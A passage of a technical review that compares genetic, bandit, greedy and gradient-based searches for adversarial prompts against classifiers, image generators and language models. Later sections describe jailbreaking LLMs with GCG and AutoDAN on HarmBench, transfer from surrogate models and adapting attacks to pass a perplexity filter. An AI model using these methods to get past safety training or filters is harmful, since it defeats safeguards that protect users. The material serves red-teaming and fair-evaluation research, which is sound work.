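In 98% of cases, the worst prompt has no helpful words. In the other 2%, it almost always has one, which AWSR deletes a third of the time. The risk of losing a helpful word in the first generation is therefore about 0.7%, compared with 44% for deleting two random words from the lists.

This calculation assumes that the fitness is exact, which it isn't for generated pictures. If a classifier mislabels half the pictures from a prompt in the long run, the success rate over eight pictures has a standard error of

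√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18.

If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, at least one will score 1/8 or less about half the time. AWSR would then delete two of that prompt's words, even though the prompt was no worse than the others.

To add noise to the earlier example, suppose the classifier mislabels 20% of the pictures from a prompt with no helpful words, and each helpful word raises that rate by ten percentage points. With eight pictures per prompt, the worst-scoring prompt has no helpful words only 48% of the time, and AWSR deletes at least one helpful word in 21% of first generations. The noise removes about half of AWSR's advantage over random deletion.

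The risk also grows as the search succeeds. In a later generation, helpful words might fill 80% of the positions. The worst of 20 such prompts typically has three helpful words out of six, so deleting two of the six at random will probably remove at least one helpful word.

| Situation | Chance of deleting at least one helpful word |
|---|---|
| Two random words from the lists | 44% |
| AWSR, random prompts, exact fitness | 0.7% |
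| AWSR, random prompts, eight pictures each | 21% |
| AWSR, 80% helpful words, exact fitness | 75% |

The last figure treats the prompts as independent, but prompts in a real population share ancestors. A late deletion also does less damage, because crossover can still pass on existing copies of the word. Even so, AWSR is safest at the start of a search, and it probably makes sense to stop deleting words once the prompts have become similar to each other.

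Even without noise, the rule can delete useful words when words interact. Suppose a prompt has only two slots, with "white" or "black" for the cat and "foggy" or "dark" for the scene. A white cat in fog and a black cat in the dark each fool the classifier 80% of the time, while a black cat in fog fools it 19% of the time and a white cat in the dark 18%. The worst prompt contains "white" and "dark", but each of these words also appears in one of the two best prompts. If AWSR deletes both, only the black cat in fog remains, and the highest possible success rate falls from 80% to 19%.

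Some words seem to help in many different prompts. Zhu and colleagues took words that appeared often in their most successful prompts, such as "foggy" and "wearing clothes", and found that new prompts containing them also produced many errors. This makes the extreme interaction in this example less likely to be typical, but it doesn't show that the words' effects add up.

### Elimination with a guarantee

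Methods for bandit problems offer a more careful way to delete options. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown, and each choice gives a noisy result. In one version, the player must identify the best arm with a set level of confidence. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) divides any method for this version into a sampling rule, which chooses the next arm, and a stopping rule, which determines when to stop and what answer to give.

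Successive elimination, a standard method, pulls every remaining arm equally often and calculates a range for each arm that very probably contains its true average. It deletes an arm only when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another arm's range. AWSR has no such test, so a single unlucky score can lead to a deletion.

Treating every prompt as an arm would give 262,144 arms in the toy problem. In *Factored Bandits*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) avoid this by treating each slot separately. Their method works if every slot has a word that beats the others by some margin, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Words in different slots may interact, as long as the best word in each slot stays the best. The example of cats in fog and darkness doesn't meet this condition, because the better colour depends on the scene.

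In each round, their algorithm tries every remaining word in a slot at least once, combined with randomly chosen words in the other slots so that the effects of those slots tend to even out. It then compares the average results within the slot and sets aside any word that is very probably worse than another. It repeats this check every round and gradually requires stronger evidence to set a word aside, so a word can return if the evidence against it weakens.

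The number of trials is the main obstacle. If Δ is the smallest amount by which the best word beats another, the upper limit that Zimmert and Seldin prove for trials of the worse word grows roughly as 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes the limit about four times as large. *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) proves a lower limit that also grows as 1/Δ², so this growth isn't just a weakness of their algorithm. By a simple calculation, a tester needs about 200 pictures from each prompt to separate success rates of 50% and 60% by two standard errors, and about 800 from each to separate 50% and 55%.

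If the effects of the slots add up, each picture provides evidence about all the words in its prompt. *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph* (2023) uses this assumption to choose which combinations to test. For a single round of elimination, a sufficient number of samples is

4σ² · M · ln(1/δ) / γ²,

where M is the total number of words in the lists, σ² measures the noise, γ is the allowed error in comparing two combinations, and δ is the risk of a mistake. After this many samples, the method can delete every combination that is worse than the best by more than 2γ, and the best one survives with probability at least 1 − δ.

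The toy problem has M = 48 words, and σ² can be 0.25 for right-or-wrong picture labels. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14,400 pictures, while AWSR makes its decision after 160. Because the formula is a worst-case guarantee, far fewer pictures might be enough in practice. The number of pictures is proportional to M, so starting with 36 words instead of 48 would save 25%, which is close to the savings in the toy problem.

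A tester could use some of this reasoning without making all the queries the guarantee requires. With 20 random prompts and eight words per slot, each word appears in 2.5 prompts on average, which produce 20 pictures. Deleting the words with the lowest average scores would use all these results, whereas AWSR uses only one prompt's score. The averages would also become more reliable as the search continued. They would still help little for the cats, because all four words have an average success rate of about 50%.

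### Lowering a word's probability

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms avoid permanently deleting words by keeping a probability for each one. They generate prompts from these probabilities, then adjust the probabilities according to which prompts scored well. The compact genetic algorithm is a simple example. *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm* (Adak and Witt, 2025) analyses a version for positions with more than two possible values.

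Every word starts with probability 1/r. In each round, the algorithm generates two prompts and compares their fitness. It raises the probability of each word in the better prompt by 1/K and lowers that of each word in the worse prompt by the same amount, so a word that appears in the same slot of both prompts keeps its probability. K is a setting that acts like population size, and a larger K makes the steps smaller.

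In the toy problem, every word starts at 12.5%. Suppose K is 40, the better prompt contains "foggy" and the worse one contains "sunny". "Foggy" then rises to 15% and "sunny" falls to 10%. "Sunny" would need four more losses to reach zero, and could recover before then if it appeared in better prompts. AWSR, by contrast, can take a word in its list from 12.5% to zero after one bad result.

If a word's probability fell to zero, the algorithm would still never generate that word again. Theoretical work therefore often keeps each probability at or above 1/((r − 1)n), which is 2.4% in the toy problem. This limit always leaves a wrongly rejected word some chance of returning, but the search keeps using a few queries on bad words.

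The probabilities can also drift the wrong way by chance. If one prompt is much better than the other because of its colour and gesture, its weather word gains probability whether or not it helped. A slot influences the result only when the rest of the two prompts score about the same. In the toy problem, the other five slots tie in about 41% of comparisons at the start, and ties become less common with more slots. Adak and Witt show that K should grow at least in proportion to r√n log n to keep this drift under control, so longer lists need smaller steps as well as more exploration.

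With a suitable K and no lower limit on the probabilities, the algorithm provably has a high probability of solving the toy problem within a number of queries proportional to n · r · log n · log r. If the actual number of queries grows at the same rate, cutting the lists from eight words to six would save about 35% of them. But the proof gives only an upper bound and leaves out the constant, so it can't be used to predict the number of queries for six slots.

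The toy problem also treats all wrong words as equally bad, while in a real list several words may be nearly as good as the best. *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax* (2026) questions whether such a problem tests longer lists, since the analysis is much the same as for two values per position, except that the best value starts with probability 1/r instead of 1/2. Adak and Witt also study a fitness that gives every value a different score. Their upper bound there grows much faster with the length of the lists, roughly as r³, though the true growth could be slower.

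Dependence between slots also increases the number of queries. In a test problem called LeadingOnes, the fitness counts correct positions only up to the first mistake, so a correct word in the fifth slot adds nothing until the first four are right. Adak and Witt (2025), in *A Runtime Analysis of the Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized LeadingOnes*, prove an upper bound on the runtime proportional to n²r² times several logarithms. For the single-prompt search from a random start, the expected number of queries is exactly n²(r − 1)²/r. With six slots, that is about 221 queries with eight words per slot and 150 with six. The dependence more than doubles the number of queries, but the shorter lists save 32%, about the same as before.

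### Diminishing returns and greedy search

Whether a tester needs a population at all depends on how the effects of different changes combine. A function f is submodular if, for any set of changes X, any larger set Y that contains X, and any new change e outside Y,

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

Suppose replacing "terrible" in the original review raises the probability of the wrong label by ten percentage points. If the function is submodular, the same replacement adds at most ten points after the search has changed other words. The search therefore never has to make a seemingly useless change to get a large gain later.

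If f is submodular and adding options never reduces it, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes. For example, if the best five changes would raise the model's output by 0.50, greedy search would raise it by at least about 0.32, which may still be too little to flip the label.

In the toy problem, each best word always adds exactly one point, which just satisfies the definition. If every slot starts out wrong, testing all 42 single-word changes would reveal all six best words without a population or crossover.

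Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that two kinds of text classifier are submodular under certain conditions. One is a simplified convolutional network, which applies filters to short groups of words and keeps each filter's strongest response in the text. Suppose a filter responds to two groups with a strength of 1 each. One change would raise the first response to 3, and another would raise the second to 2. The second change adds 1 to the filter's strongest response if made alone, but nothing if made after the first, because the strongest response is already 3.

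The proof requires that the groups of words don't overlap, that a stronger filter response never lowers the final score, and that no permitted substitution weakens any filter's response. It also leaves out softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory. For the proof to hold, its memory must be a single number, certain weights must be positive, and the update function must flatten out as its input grows.

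Ordinary classifiers don't meet these conditions. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had 512 memory units, and neither proof covers transformers such as BERT. They also show that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard for classifiers in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

The guarantee also requires more work than most greedy searches do. For the guarantee, the value of a set of positions is the best result from any combination of substitutes there. With five positions and three substitutes each, calculating that value exactly could require testing 1,024 versions of the text, counting the original word as an option at each position. A practical search usually keeps its earlier substitutes and tests only the next change.

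Liu and colleagues tested directly for submodularity on 300 texts, 100 each from AG-News, SST and IMDB, with a different classifier for each collection. Only one text, from SST, passed. A text fails if it has even one violation, so the result doesn't show how large the violations are. In the paper's BERT example, they were tiny.

Even small violations of submodularity can make a guarantee useless. For a submodular function, Liu and colleagues prove that their local search reaches at least half of the best possible value if some word has more than two substitutes. If the function is not submodular, the guarantee subtracts a penalty from the best value before halving it. The penalty depends on how far the joint effect of two changes can exceed the sum of their separate effects. For a text with 30 substitutes in total and an excess of at most one percentage point, the penalty is 0.78 if the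 search finds a text with three changes and the best text has three different changes. If the best text reaches a probability of 0.90, the search is guaranteed to reach only (0.90 − 0.78)/2 = 0.06.

Noise also weakens greedy search, because it has to compare the small effects of single changes. Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with dropout left on at 5%, so its output varied between queries. Changing one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of news articles, while a method that changed up to five words per step succeeded on 45.4%. They suggest that a larger combined effect was easier to distinguish from the noise, but their method also used gradients to choose the words, which may explain part of the gain.

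Local search can still work well without a guarantee. Liu and colleagues report that, on IMDB with an LSTM, local search succeeded on 99.3% of reviews with an average of 665 queries, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 94.6% with 2,257. On SNLI, local search succeeded on 42.8% of examples with 128 queries, and the genetic algorithm on 33.8% with 2,989.

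## Comparisons with gradient-based attacks

Almost every search described so far tests a word by sending the target model a text that contains it. A tester with white-box access can instead use the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all one-word changes at once. This takes one forward pass, in which the model computes an output from the text, and one backward pass, which works back through the model to calculate the gradients.

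### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used such estimates to attack a classifier of news articles. The estimate concerns the loss, a number that rises as the model moves away from the correct label. Inside the model, each word is a vector. If a is the vector of the current word, b the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the loss at a, the estimated change in the loss is the inner product

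(b − a) · g.

The original formula uses one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word. The result is the same because looking up a word's vector is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all word vectors (*ADAPT*, 2026).

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The plot is dull" negative with 78% confidence, and each of its word vectors has two numbers. "Dull" lies at (1.0, 2.0), where the gradient is (0.4, −0.1). Replacing it with "quiet", at (2.0, 1.0), moves the vector by (1.0, −1.0), so the estimated change is 1.0 × 0.4 + (−1.0) × (−0.1) = 0.50. The table compares the estimates for four words with the changes a forward pass would give.

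| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | New confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | (0.8, 2.2) | −0.10 | −0.11 | 87% |
| slow | (1.5, 2.0) | +0.20 | +0.16 | 66% |
| quiet | (2.0, 1.0) | +0.50 | +0.35 | 55% |
| leisurely | (4.0, 1.0) | +1.30 | −0.05 | 82% |

The estimates are good for the two nearest words but badly wrong for "leisurely", which has the highest estimate but makes the classifier more confident. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. If the loss curves, the error in the estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a word twice as far away in the same direction has about four times the error. *ADAPT* calls it an assumption that the gradient predicts the effect of a whole swap.

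HotFlip still needs far fewer passes than testing every change exactly. Its beam search takes about b · r forward passes and as many backward passes, where b is the beam width and r is the number of changes. Exact testing would take about b · r · L · V forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of V characters. With a beam width of 10, ten changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 100 passes of each kind, while exact testing needs about 1.4 million forward passes.

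On AG-News, HotFlip changed single characters and made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. It did much better than a greedy search that tried random character changes, but random changes are a weaker baseline than a genetic algorithm.

Swapping whole words was harder because Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and to have the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences from SST, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Restricting the word space limits a gradient-based search just as it limits other searches.

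### Testing a shortlist

Later methods use the estimate only to choose which words to test. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) looks for extra words that help a language model perform a task it wasn't trained for, so its search raises the probability of the correct label. At each step, the search estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary at one position, keeps the best k, and tests each with a forward pass. In the example above, a shortlist of two would contain "leisurely" and "quiet", and two forward passes would show that only "quiet" helps. The estimate doesn't have to rank the words correctly, as long as at least one good word reaches the shortlist.

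The language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the SST sentences correctly with words found this way, compared with 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. The words made little sense. The best set for RoBERTa, for example, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023. AutoPrompt chooses a position before comparing candidates, while GCG compares shortlisted candidates from every position in the same step. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) credits this change with a substantial improvement at the same computational complexity.

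The arithmetic of one step shows how much the gradient removes. Suppose GCG is choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Stage | Single-token swaps left |
|---|---|
| All possible swaps | about 640,000 |
| Best 256 tokens for each position, by gradient | 5,120 |
| Random sample that the model tests | 512 |

GCG uses one backward pass to discard 99.2% of the possible swaps before testing any of them. It then tests a random tenth of the rest and keeps the swap with the lowest loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the one the tester wants. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates, compared with about 320 million if every step tested every swap.

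The gradient therefore offers another adaptive way to reduce the word space. AWSR permanently deletes words from its lists, but GCG makes a new shortlist at every step, so a token it left out can return once the rest of the text changes. GCG also evaluates each token separately, whereas AWSR evaluates two words by the score of a whole prompt.

How much the gradient ranking helps depends on the size of the word space. *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, a 2026 paper, includes experiments with a vocabulary of only two tokens. A shortlist of two then contains every token, so the ranking has no effect unless the shortlist is cut to one. The animal template of Zhu and colleagues is closer to this case than to GCG's. If each of its seven lists holds eight words, a prompt has only 49 possible one-word changes, and trying them all would take less than a tenth of the tests in one GCG step. Even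 a full vocabulary is manageable for a single position. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) notes that testing every one-token prompt takes one forward pass per token, which would be 32,000 passes here. Testing every two-token prompt would take about a billion.

A shortlist can also work with approximate information. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradients with predictions from the model's internal state, which avoids the backward pass, and success rates were about the same. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) shortens the list further by ranking the candidates with a small draft model. The target then tests at most B/R of the B candidates, where R is a setting, and fewer when the two models agree more closely. With 512 candidates and R = 8, it would test at most 64. This filter doesn't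 depend on gradients, so a genetic algorithm could in principle use it too.

For classifiers, the advantage of gradients is less clear. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, ranking words by masking or deleting them did at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 comparisons.

### Continuous relaxation

Another approach lets each position hold a mixture of words while the search runs. The gradient can then adjust the mixture smoothly. One such method, Gumbel-softmax, gives word i the weight

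exp((ln pᵢ + nᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + nⱼ)/τ),

where pᵢ is the word's current probability, nᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature. Without the noise, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for "foggy", "rainy" and "sunny" give the same weights at τ = 1. At τ = 0.25, the weights become 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%, which is close to a real choice of one word. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023) uses this method to find small prompt changes that make Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, draw the wrong picture.

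PEZ, a related method, moves a point through the space of word vectors. At each step, it finds the nearest real words, computes the gradient at those words and uses it to move the point. Each step takes only one forward and one backward pass, but the point can drift far from any real word.

### Practical differences

| | Genetic algorithm that swaps words | Gradient shortlist (GCG) | Continuous relaxation |
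|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually output scores; some versions need only labels | Gradients | Gradients |
| Passes per step | One forward pass per candidate | One backward pass, then one forward pass per candidate | Usually one of each |
| Memory | Enough to run the model | More, because the backward pass uses stored intermediate results | More, for the same reason |
| Fluency | Depends on the word lists and constraints | Usually poor unless the search restricts the tokens | Poor unless the loss rewards fluency |
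| Closed models | Can query them directly | Needs a substitute model | Needs a substitute model |
| Typical failure | Too few queries, or scores too noisy to guide selection | No good token on the shortlist | A good mixture with no good word near it |

To attack a closed model, a tester can run the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and send the resulting text to the closed one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Under Pressure*, using GCG on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that language models should refuse. An attack succeeded if a separate judge model decided that the target had complied. The target was Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one, and the transferred texts succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so more work on the surrogate didn't help much. The paper names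 one surrogate when it describes the experiment and a much smaller one when it gives the results, so it is hard to tell how far the 15% reflects a poor match between surrogate and target.

Gradients from a surrogate can also support a search that queries the closed model directly. The gradients would be used to shortlist candidates, and queries to the closed model would test them, so a poor match between the two models would waste some queries but would not determine the result. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) groups surrogate-based methods with random search and genetic algorithms as methods that need no gradients from the target.

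Gradients are unavailable or impractical when part of the system isn't differentiable, is too large, or produces random output. All three problems can arise with image generators. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, avoided computing gradients through the generator because of the computation involved. They point out that GCG's usual settings would require at least 512 images per step just to test the candidates. At DALL·E 3's price of $0.12 per image, one step would cost about $61.

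### Queries and computing cost

One method can use fewer queries but more computation than the other. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a library for testing language models, therefore tracks forward passes, running time and floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic calculations a computer performs) separately.

A forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs for a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. One GCG step with 512 candidates therefore takes about as much computation as 515 forward passes, and almost all of it goes into testing candidates, since the gradient accounts for only three of those passes. The full genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues takes 6,160 queries, which would require about as much computation as 12 GCG steps on the same model with texts of the same length. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses GCG to reconstruct a model's input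 from its output, and its 700 steps with 700 candidates each took about 490,700 forward passes.

A genetic algorithm needs much more compute if a language model rewrites its candidates, as in the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues (2023). This AutoDAN is unrelated to a gradient-based method of the same name. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the compute per step on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. One step of the genetic algorithm took 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, nearly five times the 3.3 × 10^14 for GCG, which uses gradients. Generating a 256-token answer took only 3.8 × 10^12 FLOPs.

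Ehghaghi and colleagues show how a query budget can hide differences in computation. They allow every attack ten queries, but one GCG "query" is a full step that includes a backward pass and 128 candidate tests. A template attack, which puts the request into a ready-made frame, sends one text per step. Both attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps on the base version of the open model Tulu 3, which had not yet had safety training. GCG used 59.3 trillion FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, while the template attack used 9.2 trillion.

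The reported FLOP totals don't match the paper's own formulas. With the average text lengths in the paper, the formulas give about 246 trillion FLOPs for one GCG step on a model of this size and 36 trillion for one template step. Both are about four times the reported totals, so the ratio between the attacks is probably more reliable than the totals.

The compute used by the judge also affects the comparison. As the target grew from 0.5 billion to seven billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. By the same formulas, a GCG step takes about 4.8 times as much compute on the larger model, while a template step takes only 1.1 times as much because the judge, whose size stays the same, does most of the computation. The remaining increases, roughly fourfold for GCG and 2.5-fold for templates, come from the extra steps.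 Larger models resisted GCG more than they resisted templates, but the difference was smaller than the difference in total compute.

### Experiments on the same models

The cleanest test of what the gradient adds comes from a harmless task, recovering prompts from pictures. Williams and colleagues generated ten pictures from each of 100 prompts, then searched for a 20-token prompt that CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions, rated as close to each picture. GCG and a random search both ran for 3,000 steps, tested 512 one-token swaps per step and kept the best. The main difference was that GCG drew its swaps from a shortlist chosen using the gradient, while the random search drew them from the whole vocabulary.

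The two performed about the same. Each found a prompt close to its best within about 25 steps and then improved slowly. GCG did well on the CLIP score, but its prompts didn't produce pictures noticeably closer to the originals. PEZ, which follows the gradient more directly, improved more slowly but ended with prompts that reproduced the pictures better. PEZ also took much less time, since one of its steps takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

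One possible explanation is that the task offers many good swaps, so 512 random ones usually include something useful. If 1% of all swaps improved the score, a random sample of 512 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. If only one swap in 100,000 did, the sample would miss them 99.5% of the time, and a good shortlist would matter far more. Differences in the number of good swaps may also explain why results vary between tasks. Williams and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues found GCG effective against the safety training of language models and PEZ ineffective, which is roughly the opposite of what Williams and colleagues found.

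That experiment did not include a genetic algorithm, but Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested one in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They ran AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues, alongside four other attacks, including GCG and a random search. They used 300 HarmBench requests and targeted ten open models of up to 13 billion parameters.

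They also tested a filter that rejects unnatural text. It blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens is too unusual, judged by how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens. The threshold lets through 99.9% of natural text. The table shows success rates averaged over the ten models.

| Condition | GCG | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 28% | 89% | 22% |
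| Filter, attack unchanged | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| Filter, attack adapted to it | 24% | 82% | 19% |

The paper reports an average of 9% for unchanged GCG with the filter, but the ten individual results average 0.9%, so the 9% is probably an error.

GCG led the genetic algorithm by six points without the fluency filter and trailed it by 15 with the filter. When both attacks took the filter into account, GCG led by five. Testing an unmodified gradient attack against a fluency filter therefore measures the effect of its missing fluency constraint more than any weakness of gradients.

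The averages also hide large differences between models, and a study of only one model could favor either attack. Without the filter, GCG did better on six models and the genetic algorithm on four. On Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests and the genetic algorithm on 1%. On Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 32% and the genetic algorithm on 61%.

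The random search beat GCG on all ten models, but it starts from a ready-made template that surrounds the request, and GCG starts without one. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their count of FLOPs leaves out the work of creating such material, for both the random search and the genetic algorithm. The experiment didn't test GCG with the template or the random search without it, so it can't separate the effect of the template from that of the search, or show that gradients are unnecessary.

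Each attack also followed its own stopping rule, so the two could test different numbers of candidates. GCG could test 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. The genetic algorithm could test 64 in each of 100 steps, or 6,400 in total, and used another language model to rewrite them. GCG's small average lead could disappear if both attacks made the same number of queries. The outcome with equal FLOPs is harder to predict, because the rewriting takes a lot of compute.

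### The case for each approach

Gradients are useful when the word space is large and the model is open. A genetic algorithm with 60 candidates can't examine 640,000 swaps in any reasonable time, while one backward pass ranks them all with about as much compute as two tests. The ranking doesn't require running the model on neighbouring texts, and it doesn't depend on which candidates a small population happens to contain. Developers who test their own models have the necessary access, so they can use gradients even if a commercial service doesn't provide them.

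Genetic search suits small word spaces and systems that a tester can't look inside. A short list of plausible words leaves few candidates for a gradient to rule out and keeps the texts readable from the start. The search can use any outcome as its fitness, including the label that a separate classifier gives to a generated picture. It runs directly on the target, so it loses no effectiveness in transfer from another model. Crossover can also make several changes in one step, whereas GCG changes one token at a time.

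The approaches can also expose different weaknesses. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. For an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, the extra training cut the success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the training covered natural-language prompts but left the model vulnerable to the unusual token sequences that GCG finds. A developer who ran only one of these attacks would have misjudged the effect of the training.

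### What a fair test must hold fixed

Ben-Tov and Sharif's software library lets a tester change the search method while keeping the target model, the loss and the inputs the same. They used it to compare 14 search methods on language models with equal computing budgets, and report that some rarely used methods beat the current defaults. This design removes the main flaw in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, where the stopping rules and starting material changed along with the search method.

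A fair test of genetic and gradient-guided search also gives both methods the same starting text, word space, length limit and tuning effort, and scores them with the same judge. The budget should include every model used, including any that rewrites candidates or judges answers. The results should cover several budgets, in both queries and FLOPs.

Like AWSR, GCG needs to be tested against a random control, in this case a shortlist drawn at random, as Williams and colleagues effectively did. A genetic algorithm needs a similar control in which every candidate is independent of the others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) made this kind of comparison for searches in which a language model writes computer programs, giving evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of tokens. The paper also reran the winning programs, and a fivefold improvement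 on one task disappeared, along with the ranking of methods that had depended on it.

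## Experiments on commercial image generators

The animal-picture search by Zhu and colleagues needs the same kind of control. It directly queried Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and targeted ResNet101, a standard image classifier. For each of ten animals, the search evolved 20 prompts over eight generations and generated eight pictures per prompt.

Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those from plain prompts such as "generate an image of dog", prompts with random words in the slots, and prompts chosen by combinatorial testing. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, chooses a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. If a cat can be white or black, sitting or running, and in sun or fog, there are eight possible prompts, but four cover every pair: white, sitting, sun; white, running, fog; black, sitting, fog; and black,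 running, sun.

The search reached an average success rate of 84.7% on a ResNet101 trained on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for combinatorial testing, 36.5% for random words and 4.1% for plain prompts. Zhu and colleagues then trained the classifier further on Animals-10, which has about 28,000 photographs and covers the ten animals more evenly, and repeated the experiment.

| Animal | Plain prompts, ImageNet | Random words, ImageNet | Search, ImageNet | Random words, Animals-10 | Search, Animals-10 |
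|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0.0% | 56.5% | 83.1% | 44.5% | 88.4% |
| Dog | 29.2% | 76.5% | 89.4% | 12.7% | 76.6% |
| Cat | 5.8% | 44.8% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 80.6% |
| Horse | 0.0% | 54.5% | 95.6% | 22.1% | 90.9% |
| Cow | 0.8% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 41.6% | 91.6% |
| Chicken | 0.0% | 3.0% | 77.2% | 46.8% | 95.9% |
| Elephant | 0.0% | 15.0% | 80.3% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| Butterfly | 5.0% | 31.0% | 92.8% | 11.6% | 81.3% |
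| Spider | 0.0% | 18.8% | 86.3% | 26.0% | 89.1% |
| Squirrel | 0.0% | 42.3% | 85.0% | 53.5% | 93.1% |
| Reported average | 4.1% | 36.5% | 84.7% | 29.3% | 85.7% |

Random words alone account for a large part of the effect. They raised the average on the first classifier by 32 percentage points, and the search added another 48. The template allows prompts for unusual images, such as a green dog in glasses, so it produces many errors before any optimisation.

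Which animals are most often misclassified also depends on the classifier. With random words, the error rate for dogs was 76.5% on the first classifier and 12.7% on the second, while for chickens it rose from 3.0% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet covers animals unevenly, with 118 subcategories of dog and only one of horse. It is unclear from the main text whether naming the wrong breed counts as an error. If it does, dogs would look unusually vulnerable.

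Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues give 160 pictures per animal for every method, but 76.5% of 160 is 122.4, which isn't a whole number of pictures. The groups probably had different sizes, because the search's success rates all match counts out of 320, the plain prompts' rates match counts out of 120, and the random-word rates on the first classifier match counts out of 400. The ten random-word rates for the second classifier also average 30.5%, not the reported 29.3%. These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking.

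### The best of 160 random prompts

The comparison is uneven because the search results cover the 20 prompts that remained after testing about 160 per animal, while each control used 20 unscreened prompts. A fairer control would score 160 random prompts and keep the best 20.

An invented example shows roughly how well this control might do. Suppose that random prompts for one animal have long-run success rates that average 36.5%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts. If a tester scores 160 of them on eight pictures each and keeps the best 20, those 20 will have a success rate of about 82% on the same pictures but about 65% on new ones, because some of the prompts were lucky. With a standard deviation of ten points, the rates would be about 69% and 45%.

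The main text doesn't make clear whether the reported 84.7% comes from new pictures or from the ones the search used to select its prompts. If the pictures were new, the search probably beat simple selection by a wide margin. Otherwise, selection alone could explain most of the search's lead over random words.

The chicken results are better evidence that the search helps. At a success rate of 3.0%, 160 random prompts would produce about 38 errors in 1,280 pictures. Even if all 38 were among the 160 pictures from the best 20 prompts, those prompts would have a success rate of only 24%, compared with the search's 77.2%. Unless the 3.0% is a serious underestimate, the search must have found combinations of words that random sampling rarely produces.

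Combinatorial testing was also at a disadvantage. If every list holds eight words, any two slots have 64 possible word pairs, so covering them all takes at least 64 prompts. Twenty prompts can cover at most 31% of them. The average success rate is also the wrong measure for this method, which spreads its tests evenly to find at least one failure of each kind. Since it doesn't favour successful words, its average should be close to that of random words, as it was here. Counting the different word pairs that caused errors would have been a better measure.

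### Words that recur

Zhu and colleagues then counted how often each word occurred in the prompts for 198 misclassified pictures, all from prompts with success rates above 87.5%. "Green" appeared in 61.0% of cases, "stretching" in 53.3%, "two" in 50.5%, "foggy" in 46.3%, "wearing clothes" in 38.1%, and "humid" and "wearing a pair of glasses" in 35.5% each. A word from a list of eight would appear 12.5% of the time if the search chose words uniformly at random.

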